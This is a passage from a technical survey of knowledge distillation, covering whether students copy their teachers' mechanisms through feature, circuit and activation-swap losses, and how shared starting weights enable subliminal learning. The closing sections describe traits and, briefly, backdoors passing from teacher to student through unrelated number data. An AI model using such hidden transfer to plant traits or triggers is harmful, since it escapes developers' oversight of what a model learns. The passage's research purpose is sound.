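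Some developers want the student to have room to differ from its teacher. In *ProFeAT* (2024), the student must learn to resist deliberately misleading images, which the teacher has not learned to do. The projector is meant to let the student take some guidance from the teacher and still differ considerably from it.

Even without the projector, matching hidden layers would not show that a student computes the way its teacher does. Every loss that compares only hidden layers is zero for the hand-built networks A and C, although A adds and C subtracts.

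### Which cues the student comes to rely on

Testing whether a loss transfers the teacher's method requires a task in which different methods can be told apart. Wu, Lubana and colleagues built one for their 2023 workshop paper, *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* They define a mechanism by the cues a model depends on. For images that vary in shape, background and other properties, a mechanism $I$ is a set of these properties. A model uses $I$ if changing only the other properties doesn't change its output. By this definition, two networks with quite different circuits share a mechanism if they respond to the same cues.

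Wu and colleagues used images that could contain three cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing joined to it, and a box of random pixels whose position in the photograph depended on the class. Including one, two or all three cues gives seven kinds of dataset. The researchers trained teachers on each kind and distilled them on each kind, for 49 combinations, then tested every student on all seven. This produced 343 accuracy scores per loss, each from three runs. All teachers and students were ResNet-18 networks, and the students never saw labels.

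With ordinary distillation, students learned the easiest cue. When both datasets contained the box, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photograph. The teacher had the same preference, so this result alone could not rule out faithful copying. But students also learned cues that their teachers had never seen. If a teacher had learned to use the box, and the distillation images contained both the box and matching clothing, the student could learn to classify by the clothing. The teacher's answers were based on the box, but they matched the clothing equally well, so its outputs did not distinguish between the two cues.

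Jacobian matching made students learn less from cues found only in their own images, and in some cases more from cues found only in the teacher's images. Most of these differences were subtle. The students' outputs were closer to the teacher's when the two datasets contained the same cues.

Contrastive distillation had a stronger effect. It sharply reduced reliance on the box when only one of the two datasets contained it, and it brought the students' outputs closest to the teacher's overall. When both datasets contained the box, students could still learn to rely on it. Training was slow, and accuracy was around 40% lower within the fixed training time. Wu and colleagues expect longer training to recover the lost accuracy. Until someone tests that, part of the reduced reliance on the box may be only because these students had learned less overall.

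A second task used strings of bits, with a hard rule that always gave the right label and an easy rule that often agreed with it. The teacher had learned only the hard rule. Students learned it too, but only when the two rules disagreed on some training examples, and they learned it more slowly when disagreements were rarer. Jacobian matching sped up the learning but still needed some examples where they disagreed. Matching the teacher's outputs will not reliably transfer its method if an easier method gives the same answers on all the training data.

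### A student trained only on features

Most of this work added Jacobian matching or contrastive distillation to another loss that guided the student's answers. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) tested what happens without that other loss. Han argues that a loss which ignores rotations can lead the student to the right arrangement of inputs, but in a rotated form that its output layer cannot use.

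The most realistic experiment started with a working student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a wider teacher from the same family, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A learned projector mapped the student's activations at several layers to the teacher's. Training lasted 2,000 steps and used no labels. Han measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

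| Training | Perplexity (three runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.15 |
| Features only | above 1,000,000 in every run |
| Outputs only | 20.77 |
| Features and outputs | 20.94 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 151,936 tokens in the student's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 151,936. The feature-trained student's perplexity was several times higher than that, and thousands of times higher in the worst run, so it was giving high probability to wrong tokens. This fits the explanation that its hidden layers had changed while the layers that take them as input were still fitted to the old activations. Adding feature training to output training made the student slightly worse in all three runs.

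Han also tried the CKA loss on a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B with its 24 decoder layers reset to random weights, using the original model as teacher. Training on CKA alone brought the student's CKA with the teacher to 0.999 but left its perplexity about three million times the teacher's. Training on outputs alone gave a perplexity 1.02 times the teacher's and a CKA of only 0.89.

That contrast is confounded because the CKA loss covered only the last token of each text, whereas the output loss covered every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token, it also failed, with a perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's. The CKA loss had done about as badly on a less damaged student, at 742 times. Sparse supervision could therefore account for some of the CKA loss's failure. The relational loss is the same quantity as the CKA loss up to a factor of two, so it can't serve as Han's check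 that the result is not peculiar to CKA.

A smaller experiment rules out a badly trained projector as the cause. Han used tiny transformers and recomputed the best possible linear projector at every step, but the student trained on features alone still agreed with the teacher's top choice only 3% of the time, against 21% for the student trained on outputs. This low agreement is unsurprising, because the output layer gets no training signal from a loss with no term for the outputs. It also doesn't show that the hidden layers failed to take on the teacher's computation. None of these comparisons tested that by freezing the hidden layers and training a new output layer on top. The second stage of FitNets, which retrains the whole student, suggests that layers prepared this way can be a good starting point.

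Students trained only to match the teacher's hidden layers do badly whether the match is measured by CKA or by the stricter Procrustes distance. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* trained six-layer BERT students to match the middle layer of a 24-layer teacher. On a test of grammatical judgement where guessing scores 0, students trained only on CKA scored 10.7 and those trained only on Procrustes distance scored 11.9. Students trained on labels and teacher outputs scored 51.5. Adding the CKA loss raised this to 52.0, and adding the Procrustes loss instead raised it to 55.0.

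The paper's case for Procrustes rests partly on a theorem that CKA can stay near 1 while the dot products between features change. The proof shrinks all the teacher's feature vectors and adds one shared component to each. A following layer could cancel that with a bias and a rescaling, so the difference is rather harmless. A simulation in the same paper gives more reason to worry about CKA. It optimised a 500-dimensional student to reproduce 22,026 nearly perpendicular directions from a 1,000-dimensional teacher. A layer in superposition relies on such directions to keep its features apart. Students optimised for CKA reached a score close to 1 but lost many of these directions, while those optimised for Procrustes distance or for the raw dot products kept the most. This result concerns the geometry of a single layer, and the paper did not look at how the trained language models solve their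 tasks.

### When a match carries the computation with it

Suppose a loss matches the student's layers 10 and 11 to two successive teacher layers through rigid maps that cannot hide a difference. The student's block 11 then has to turn the first pattern of activations into the second, as the teacher's block does, at least on the training inputs. If the loss also matches the outputs, the blocks after layer 11 have to turn the second pattern into the teacher's answer. Matching many layers this way fixes the steps between them, though a block could still carry out its step with different heads. Matching one layer fixes only the activations at that layer, and matching many layers through a separate flexible projector for each removes most of the constraint on the steps between them.

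Even a good match may hold only on inputs like the training text. In one of Han's runs, the CKA between the student and its teacher was 0.998 on the kind of text used for training but 0.53 on another kind of text.

A direct way to test a match is to put the teacher's activations into the student and see whether the student's later layers can use them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPMD*, using competition mathematics problems. When the teacher was a version of the student with further reinforcement learning, its activations improved the student's answers even when inserted unchanged. For a less closely related pair, they trained two kinds of map from teacher to student. A map trained to bring the teacher's activations as close as possible to the student's could severely disrupt the student's writing, so closeness alone did not make the activations usable. A map trained to improve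 the output of the student's later layers raised the student's accuracy at several depths.

They then turned this into a training method. They first froze both models and trained maps $P$ that add the teacher's information to the student's activations, $\tilde h_S = h_S + P h_T$, and judged the maps by whether the student's outputs came closer to the teacher's. Then they removed the teacher and trained the student to produce $\tilde h_S$ on its own text. The table gives accuracy on 40 AMC problems, with 16 attempts at each.

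| Teacher → student | Untrained student | On-policy distillation | Matching aligned features | *OPMD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.5% | 35.3% | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on maths → Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.5% | 33.1% | 29.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on maths → Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 37.2% | 38.8% | 38.9% | 41.4% |

In the second stage, the student trained on hidden activations alone, as Han's did, but it did not collapse. Its targets, unlike those of Han's student, were activations that its own later layers could already use. The comparison somewhat favors the method because it counts only the second stage's training steps. The test also had only 40 problems.

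It is less clear whether the student has learned the teacher's method. The maps had to carry whatever improved the outputs, but the student could learn its own way to produce the resulting activations. Shi, Li and colleagues put only the changes to some intermediate layers into the original student. It then chose solution methods more like those of the fully trained student, but was still much less accurate. The experiment compares only versions of the student, so it doesn't show that the methods are the teacher's.

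*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) went further by intervening on the student's own components. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reasoned about which diagnosis codes fit a hospital patient's record. The students learned from the teacher's text and also learned to attend to the same parts of the record and code list as the teacher did when it chose a code. The method selected the relevant attention heads in each model, but the loss pooled them, so no student head had to correspond to a particular teacher head.

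After training, Saha Roy found the heads that mattered most to the student's choice between two similar codes. Copying their outputs into a run on another patient's record shows how much of the original choice those heads can restore by themselves, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as copying every head. For SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, the results were:

- 0.416 before training
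- 0.476 to 0.532 after training on the teacher's text alone
- 0.771 after training on the text and the attention targets

The two trained versions did not detectably differ in accuracy on the coding task, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the change. The effect disappeared when the training used random positions or arbitrary teacher heads as targets. For a Qwen3-4B student, whose heads already accounted for most of the choice, the gain over training on text alone was only 0.027.

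The score measures how much the student's choice depends on a few heads. Relying on fewer heads makes the choice easier to inspect, and on two sets of documents the student's heads did attend more to the evidence that human coders had marked. The score does not show that these heads do what the teacher's heads do, and Saha Roy does not claim to have copied the teacher's algorithm. Three other measures of mechanism showed no difference between the two ways of training. A test planned in advance, which checked whether the student's decisions changed as they should when the evidence changed, also showed no improvement.

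*MCD* (2026) proposes a measure that would compare the teacher and student more directly. It removes the evidence in the prompt that the teacher relies on, then compares the resulting changes in the two networks' output probabilities. This would tend to detect a student that matched the teacher's layers but used them differently. It would also tend to detect a student like DistilGPT-2, in which Faumi and Sumanathilaka found heads with moderate CKA to GPT-2's name movers, none of which attended selectively to the right name.

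## Training students to copy a specific circuit

A loss on whole layers trains the student to match everything in the teacher's layers, although only a few attention heads may matter for a given task. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace identify the heads that carry out one task in the teacher, pair them with heads in the student, and train those heads to resemble the teacher's. The latest version also tests more directly whether the student learned the teacher's mechanism.

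The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students are 1- and 3-billion-parameter models from the same family. In the entity-tracking task, the prompt describes objects in lettered boxes, and the model has to name what one box contains. The theory-of-mind task uses stories from a dataset that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built for *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In these stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes unseen by the other, and the model has to say what one of them believes.

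### Finding and pairing the heads

The method has three steps:

1. Find the teacher's heads for the task. For entity tracking, the researchers use path patching with scrambled prompts, and keep the heads whose replacement most reduces the probability of the right answer. They start with heads that affect the answer directly and work backwards. For theory of mind, they ablate heads and keep the ones that matter most.
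2. Pair the heads. They ablate each relevant head in both models and give each student head the teacher head with the most similar effect.
3. Train the student on the teacher's answers, with an added CKA loss on the pairs.

The measure of effect in step 2 is odd. Write $P_S$ for the student's performance, and $P_S(h)$ and $P_T(h)$ for what remains in each model after ablating head $h$. The paper defines the drop for a student head as $P_S - P_S(h_S)$ and the drop for a teacher head as $P_S - P_T(h_T)$, so both start from the student's baseline. That baseline cancels in the comparison:

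$$\big|(P_S - P_S(h_S)) - (P_S - P_T(h_T))\big| = \big|P_T(h_T) - P_S(h_S)\big|$$

The method therefore pairs heads by the performance left after ablation. Suppose ablating one of the 1B student's heads lowers its accuracy from 0.68 to 0.60, a drop of 0.08. The teacher starts at 0.85. Ablating one of its heads leaves 0.77, also a drop of 0.08, and ablating another leaves 0.62, a drop of 0.23. The formula pairs the student head with the second, because 0.62 is closer to 0.60. If no single ablation took the teacher below 0.68, almost every student head would be paired with the same teacher head. The real pairs must include several teacher heads, since the researchers report a rank correlation across them.

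Even comparing true drops would not account for what each head does. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) sorts the entity-tracking heads of a Llama model by role, listing 40 position detectors, 28 position transmitters and 68 value fetchers, which copy the object from the right place. Matching heads by their drops could pair a position detector with a value fetcher if the two were equally important.

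The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c}\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(K_S^{(c)}, K_T^{(c)})\big)$$

where $c$ runs over the pairs, $K_S^{(c)}$ and $K_T^{(c)}$ hold the dot products between inputs for the two heads, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For the 1B student on entity tracking there are 34 pairs, so an average CKA of 0.37 adds 0.5 × 34 × 0.63, or about 10.7, to the loss. Training changes only the circuit's heads, 11–15% of the student's total, and the key and value weights they share with neighbouring heads.

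### Results on the two tasks

The table gives the full student's accuracy after each kind of training. The teachers scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind. The figures come from the paper's full tables. Three of the figures for probabilities and whole layers are 0.01 or 0.02 lower in the paper's main text.

| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
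|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| *All parameters* | | | | |
| Teacher's answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| *Circuit heads only* | | | | |
| Teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| CKA on paired heads, no answers | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Answers and CKA on randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
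| Answers and CKA on whole layers | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Answers and CKA on paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Circuit distillation gave the highest accuracy in every column, though its lead over training on the teacher's probabilities was only 0.01 for the larger student on theory of mind. Random pairing left the students worse than no training, so it mostly shows that matching unrelated heads does harm. The whole-layer control is more informative. It matched the full attention output of each student layer containing a circuit head to that of the teacher layer at the same relative depth, and it came within 0.02 or 0.03 of circuit distillation.

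Part of that gap may come from the relative weight of the two losses. For the 1B student on entity tracking, the whole-layer loss covered 13 layers and the head loss covered 34 pairs, with the same $\lambda$. If each loss sums its terms, the head loss could contribute up to 17 and the whole-layer loss up to 6.5.

The researchers found that the advantage over whole-layer matching was statistically significant except for the 3B student on theory of mind. Their test compares two trained models on the same questions, so it accounts for chance variation in the choice of questions but not in training.

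These gains look less special because, in the same paper, students fine-tuned on arithmetic without a teacher matched or beat circuit distillation on entity tracking, scoring 0.77 and 0.83. The teacher had gained its own advantage from the same arithmetic training, which strengthens the entity-tracking circuit that Llama models already have.

### Whether the student's heads took on the teacher's roles

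To test for transfer, Wadhwa and colleagues compared the 1B entity-tracking students with the teacher on prompts they had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Answers and CKA on paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the right object, three pairs | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal importance, 34 pairs | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
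| Trained heads among the 20 most important | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The rise in CKA to 0.71 shows that the loss worked on new prompts, which is unsurprising since the students were trained on that score. The rise was specific to the paired heads, as CKA between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

The attention result is better evidence of transfer because the loss did not include attention weights. After circuit distillation, the student's value fetchers put 56% of their attention on the object in the right box. But the researchers chose the three pairs only from those where each head was already among the 20 strongest value fetchers in its own model, so the test excludes any pairs with mismatched roles.

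For the last two rows, they patched each head to measure its effect on the answer, then checked whether the student heads with the largest effects were paired with the teacher heads with the largest effects. The correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.27 from training on answers alone, suggests that the student came to divide the work among its heads more as the teacher does. With only 34 pairs, though, the rough 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.25 to 0.75 and from −0.1 to 0.6 respectively. The patching also covered only the heads that act directly on the answer, so it doesn't show whether the position detectors and transmitters transferred.

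The "answers only" column is a rare direct test of ordinary distillation. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while the paired heads stayed about as unlike the teacher's as before. Training the whole 1B student on answers improved the full model by seven points, but the circuit running alone went only from 0.65 to 0.66, so most of the improvement must have come from parts of the student outside the circuit. Ordinary distillation can evidently improve a student at a task without making the matching heads much more like the teacher's.

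The comparison could miss some convergence towards the teacher because the heads were not well paired. Before training, the pairs' CKA of 0.37 was barely higher than that of unpaired heads. The student also saw only the teacher's answers, and one trained on the teacher's probabilities might have converged more.

### Training on swapped activations

CKA compares the representations in two heads but gives little evidence of how the rest of the network uses them. Interchange intervention training trains that use directly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way to make a network follow a known procedure. An experimenter patches some activations from one input into a run on another, and trains the network to give the answer the procedure would give after the corresponding swap.

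Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose $h_1$ should stand for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. Run the network on (false, true), which gives $h_2 = 0.5$, but take $h_1 = 0.45$ from a run on (true, false). Both stored values now mean "true", yet the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this. One training step on a failed swap corrected all of them without changing any ordinary answer.

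Replacing the known procedure with a teacher turns this into a distillation method. The four hand-built networks from earlier sections show what it can detect. Run each on (2, 1), but take the first hidden unit from a run on (5, 3):

| Network | Output without the swap | Output with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A (adds) | 3 | 6 |
| B (adds, second unit tripled) | 3 | 6 |
| C (subtracts) | 1 | 4 |
| D (adds, stores only the sum) | 3 | 8 |

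A and B still agree after the swap, but A and D no longer do, because D's first unit holds the whole sum. If the experimenter swaps the entire hidden layer, A and D both give 8.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. Let $N$ be a set of student activations and $\Pi(N)$ the teacher activations aligned with it. For an input $x$ and a second input $x'$, the loss is

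$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{CE}\Big(S_{N \leftarrow N(x')}(x),\; T_{\Pi(N) \leftarrow \Pi(N)(x')}(x)\Big)$$

where the subscripts mean that the activations take their values from $x'$, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two models' softened predictions. They added this to DistilBERT's usual losses.

In the paper's illustration, both models predict a hidden last word after "I ate some", but their middle-layer activations for the second word are replaced with those from a sentence about water being solid. After this swap, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student "salad". Training then moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. No real sentence produces this combination of activations, so ordinary distillation would never train the student on it.

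Their students had three or six of the teacher's twelve layers and were initialized with copies of some of them. Training swapped one randomly chosen aligned layer at a time, for 30% of the tokens. Swap training lowered the six-layer student's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text from 15.7 to 13.6. A version that also aligned the last hidden layers during swaps reached 13.5 and raised the average score on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark from 75.8 to 77.1.

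These are gains in performance. Wu, Geiger and colleagues did not report how often a trained student responded to new swaps the way its teacher did, which would have been the natural test of whether it had learned the teacher's mechanism. Their swaps also replaced a layer's entire representation at a token, so the loss constrains what information each position carries at each depth, but not which attention heads put it there.

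The loss also ignores activations outside the alignment, so other parts of the student could affect the answer. *InterpBench* (2024) fixes this with a strict version, which checks that swapping unaligned components leaves the output unchanged. The benchmark contains 85 small transformers trained to implement circuits known in advance, and one trained on a simplified form of GPT-2's circuit for the names task. All passed both the ordinary and the strict test on every validation example. So a circuit can be transferred precisely to a small network when someone can write the whole circuit down.

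More recent work has used the idea for other purposes. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a replica of a classifier's final layers to react as the original does when a random 20% of the neurons are swapped. This helps a language model explain the classifier's decisions. The training also pulls the replica's weights towards the original's, which would not work for a smaller student because the two designs must be identical. The on-policy method of Shi, Li and colleagues also judges the teacher's activations by their effect on later layers, but doesn't swap activations between inputs.

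### Avoiding the pairing

Later work has mostly tried to avoid pairing teacher and student heads. *KDFP* (2026) leaves attention heads out of its distillation loss because heads specialise independently in pretrained models and a meaningful match is hard to guarantee. It suggests crosscoders as a possible way to find such a match.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a student that keeps some of its teacher's attention heads. The researchers ablated each head of a 1B Llama model to find the 20 that mattered most for looking up items in a list. They kept those and replaced the other 492 with components that need less compute and maintain a running summary of the text. After distillation, 11 of the 20 heads were still critical to the task, compared with 5 of the 492 replacements.

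Saha Roy's attention targets also avoid pairing heads, and his controls suggest that the choice of student heads matters less than one would expect, at least in SmolLM3-3B. There, he trained the 40 student heads that most opposed the right decision instead of the 40 that most supported it. The student's most important heads then restored about 0.84 of the choice between similar codes, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for the usual selection. In both cases, most of these important heads had already mattered before training. In his other student, Qwen3-4B, training the opposing heads was harmful. The method also showed no advantage over training on the teacher's text alone when he trained students on question answering or, in a pilot, on programming.

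### When circuit distillation is possible

Circuit distillation requires a circuit that has already been identified, and Wadhwa and colleagues chose their two tasks because earlier research had mapped the circuits. The method also requires access to both models' activations, so developers who can only collect a teacher's text can't use it.

The method also depends on the student already having a weak form of the skill. Before this training, the 1B model tracked entities with 68% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing, and its own circuit reached 65% with all other heads ablated. If a student were guessing, ablating any head would leave it guessing, so the effects would not distinguish its heads and the pairing would be arbitrary. DistilGPT-2, in which Faumi and Sumanathilaka found no working name movers, would be much harder to teach this way. In experiments so far, the loss has strengthened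 heads the student already used and made them more like the teacher's, but nobody has used it to give a student a circuit it lacked.

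## The effect of starting from the teacher's weights

The students in the circuit distillation experiments already had a weak form of the teacher's circuit. Many students start with much more than that, because their developers build them from the teacher's weights or start both networks from the same base model. Experiments that vary only the starting weights help separate what a student inherited from what it learned. They have also shown that a student with its teacher's starting weights can pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

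### Students built from their teachers

DistilBERT and the Minitron student that Haskins and Adams studied both started with half of their teachers' layers. NVIDIA, Minitron's developer, also made a version that keeps all 32 of Llama's layers but narrows them, cutting the residual stream from 4,096 dimensions to 3,072. Both versions of Minitron start from the Llama weights left after pruning, and distillation repairs the damage from pruning.

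Sanh and colleagues measured how much DistilBERT benefited from the weights copied from its teacher. They left out one part of its training at a time and recorded the change in its average score on the GLUE benchmark.

| Ingredient left out | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Copied starting weights (random ones instead) | −3.7 |
| Loss on the teacher's output probabilities | −3.0 |
| Loss aligning the hidden states | −1.5 |
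| Ordinary language-model loss | −0.3 |

With that amount of training, copying the teacher's weights helped the student more than learning from the teacher's outputs did. A randomly initialized student would probably have caught up somewhat with longer training.

In 2023 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues compared ways of distilling BERT and found that students starting from the teacher's lower layers did considerably better than students starting from its higher ones, by up to 17.8 percentage points on one question-answering task. The choice of layers made little difference when the students also learned to match the teacher's attention.

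### Starting points between the teacher and random weights

These comparisons measure performance, but a student can perform well without imitating its teacher closely. In 2021 Samuel Stanton and colleagues measured how closely student image classifiers imitate their teachers. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but after ordinary distillation the two still disagreed on many images.

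To find out why, they started students at points on a line between random weights $\theta_r$ and the trained teacher's weights $\theta_T$:

$$\theta_S = \lambda\,\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training converged to a poor value of the distillation loss, and the student still disagreed with the teacher. With $\lambda$ at 0.375, the loss fell to its best value and the two networks agreed on nearly every image. Plots of the loss showed that this student had ended up in the same basin (a connected region of good weights) as the teacher, while the students that started further from the teacher had ended up in other basins.

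Stanton and colleagues started students at different points on the line between random weights and the teacher's weights. Students that started close enough to the teacher found its solution, but past a surprisingly abrupt threshold they never did, even though that solution had the lowest loss. The study measured agreement in outputs, but two networks of the same design in the same basin also have similar weights, so the close match in outputs probably came with a close match inside. Nobody can run the same test on a student that is smaller than its teacher, because no line connects their weights.

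### Why a shared start can pass on a trait

Alex Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that a student that starts from the teacher's weights can pick up the teacher's preferences even from data that seems unrelated to them. They told a language model in its instructions that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that could refer to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning and also found it with computer code and written reasoning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to learned capabilities and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present.

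Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start should have this effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the algebra at its core. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small training step $\Delta_T$ towards some trait. Let $x$ be any input at all, and let the matrix $J$ list how much each output on $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's new outputs are

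$$f_T(x) \approx f_0(x) + J\Delta_T$$

The student still has the old weights, so its outputs are $f_0(x)$ and the gap between the two is $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared gap, with learning rate $\alpha$, its weights change by

$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

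The student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it unless the teacher's step left the outputs on $x$ unchanged. The teacher's step was a gradient step on its own loss, $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T$, so to first order the student's step changes that loss by $-(\alpha/\varepsilon)\|J\Delta_T\|^2$, which is never an increase. The student gets closer to the trait without having seen an example of it. If the KL divergence replaces the squared gap, the student still never moves against the teacher's change, because the extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$ is positive semidefinite.

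The shared start is what makes the sign certain. If the student begins at other weights, with outputs $f'_0(x)$ and its own matrix $J'$, its step is

$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, J'^\top\big[\,f_0(x) - f'_0(x) + J\Delta_T\,\big]$$

The difference $f_0 - f'_0$ does not depend on the trait and is usually far larger than $J\Delta_T$. The trait-dependent term in the inner product, $\alpha\,\Delta_T^\top J'^\top J\Delta_T$, can be positive or negative.

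A network with three weights illustrates both cases. The input, always 1, feeds one hidden unit through weight $w$. The hidden unit feeds a trait output through weight $a$ and an unrelated output through weight $b$. The teacher starts with all three weights at 1. Training on the trait raises $w$ and $a$ to 1.1, so the trait output goes from 1 to 1.21 and the unrelated output from 1 to 1.1. Three students then learn to match only the unrelated output, using many small gradient steps. As a control, each also learns from the teacher as it was before training.

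| Student's starting weights | Trait output, trained teacher | Trait output, untrained teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 1.049 | 1.000 | +0.049 |
| $w$ = 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.832 | +0.055 |
| $a$ = −1 | −1.049 | −1.000 | −0.049 |

All three students match the trained teacher exactly on the output they learned from. The student that starts from the same weights acquires about a quarter of the teacher's gain of 0.21. The student whose $a$ has the opposite sign moves away from the trait. The student with a different $w$ also acquires the trait, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem proves that a shared start is enough to fix the direction of the first step, but not that it is necessary.

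### What happens after the first step

Real training takes many steps, and after the first, each one starts from weights the teacher never had. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts, using a small experiment from Cloud and colleagues' work. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the teacher's original weights and learned to match only the three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

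At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's distillation loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were weakly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. They then trained other students with the shared component removed from every update. Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the distillation loss followed the same curve as before.

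Only one of the two students could read digits, although both had matched the teacher's extra outputs about equally well. This ability came from the path gradient descent took through the weights, and the loss did not require it.

A student can fail to pick up a teacher's trait even when both start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen tested this in ordinary networks, as controls for a study of quantum circuits. They trained one base network on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The teacher was a copy further trained to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student was another copy trained only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In small convolutional networks, the student picked up essentially none of the confusion. In a very narrow fully connected network it picked up about 40%, and in wider ones less. In terms of the theorem, $J\Delta_T$ was close to zero, because the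 part of the teacher's weight change that mattered for clothing hardly affected its outputs for digits.

Zhang and Chen also found that transfer can fall when the teacher has moved too far from the shared starting weights, because the first-order approximation then becomes inaccurate. Transfer may therefore be weaker from a teacher that trained for a long time after the two networks separated.

### Traits that pass between different models

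Cloud and colleagues tested whether teacher and student need a shared starting point by training one language model on numbers generated by another. Traits mostly did not transfer, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where they transferred in both directions. Those two models had been trained from the same starting point. The results fitted the theorem so well that a shared starting point came to look necessary.

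In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't. They used families of small open models whose pretraining differs in known ways. Some started from the same random weights but were trained on the text in a different order, some started from different random weights but were trained on the same text in the same order, and some shared neither. They also pretrained two new Pythia models, because the released ones that were supposed to have different random weights did not.

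The teachers were fine-tuned to complete prompts like "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. Each teacher then wrote number sequences, and students trained on 10,000 of them. The trait was measured as the probability that a student gave to the animal's name on 50 new prompts. Each student had a matched control, trained the same way on number sequences from the teacher's base model, which had not been fine-tuned to prefer the animal.

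Transfer between different models was weak and depended on the training settings, so averages would have hidden it. Tang and colleagues instead counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models, and compared this count with the counts they got after shuffling the labels of students and controls. For Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 students beat every control, and shuffling the labels gave a count above 586 only 5% of the time. The gains below cover only students that beat every control and are in percentage points relative to the matched control.

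| What teacher and student share | Students beating every control | Median gain among them | Median gain, dog preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Random starting weights | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Data order | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| *OLMo* | | | |
| Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 | – |
| Random starting weights | 37% | 2.1 | – |
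| Text corpus | 48% | 3.4 | – |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | – |
| *Between designs* | | | |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat its controls, so they understate the advantage of starting from the same model as the teacher. They also pool all four animals, which makes sharing a data order look better than sharing nothing, although it looks worse for dogs alone. Like-for-like comparisons found no significant difference in average gain between the two. In Pythia, sharing the random weights from which pretraining began helped. In OLMo, sharing the initial weights or the pretraining corpus made no detectable difference, while starting from the same finished model did.

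Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to the "same model" rows, because two models that start from the same random weights but are pretrained on different text have quite different weights by the time distillation starts. The effect is strongest in the "same model" rows, so the theorem may well describe most of the transfer there. The rest of the transfer must have another explanation.

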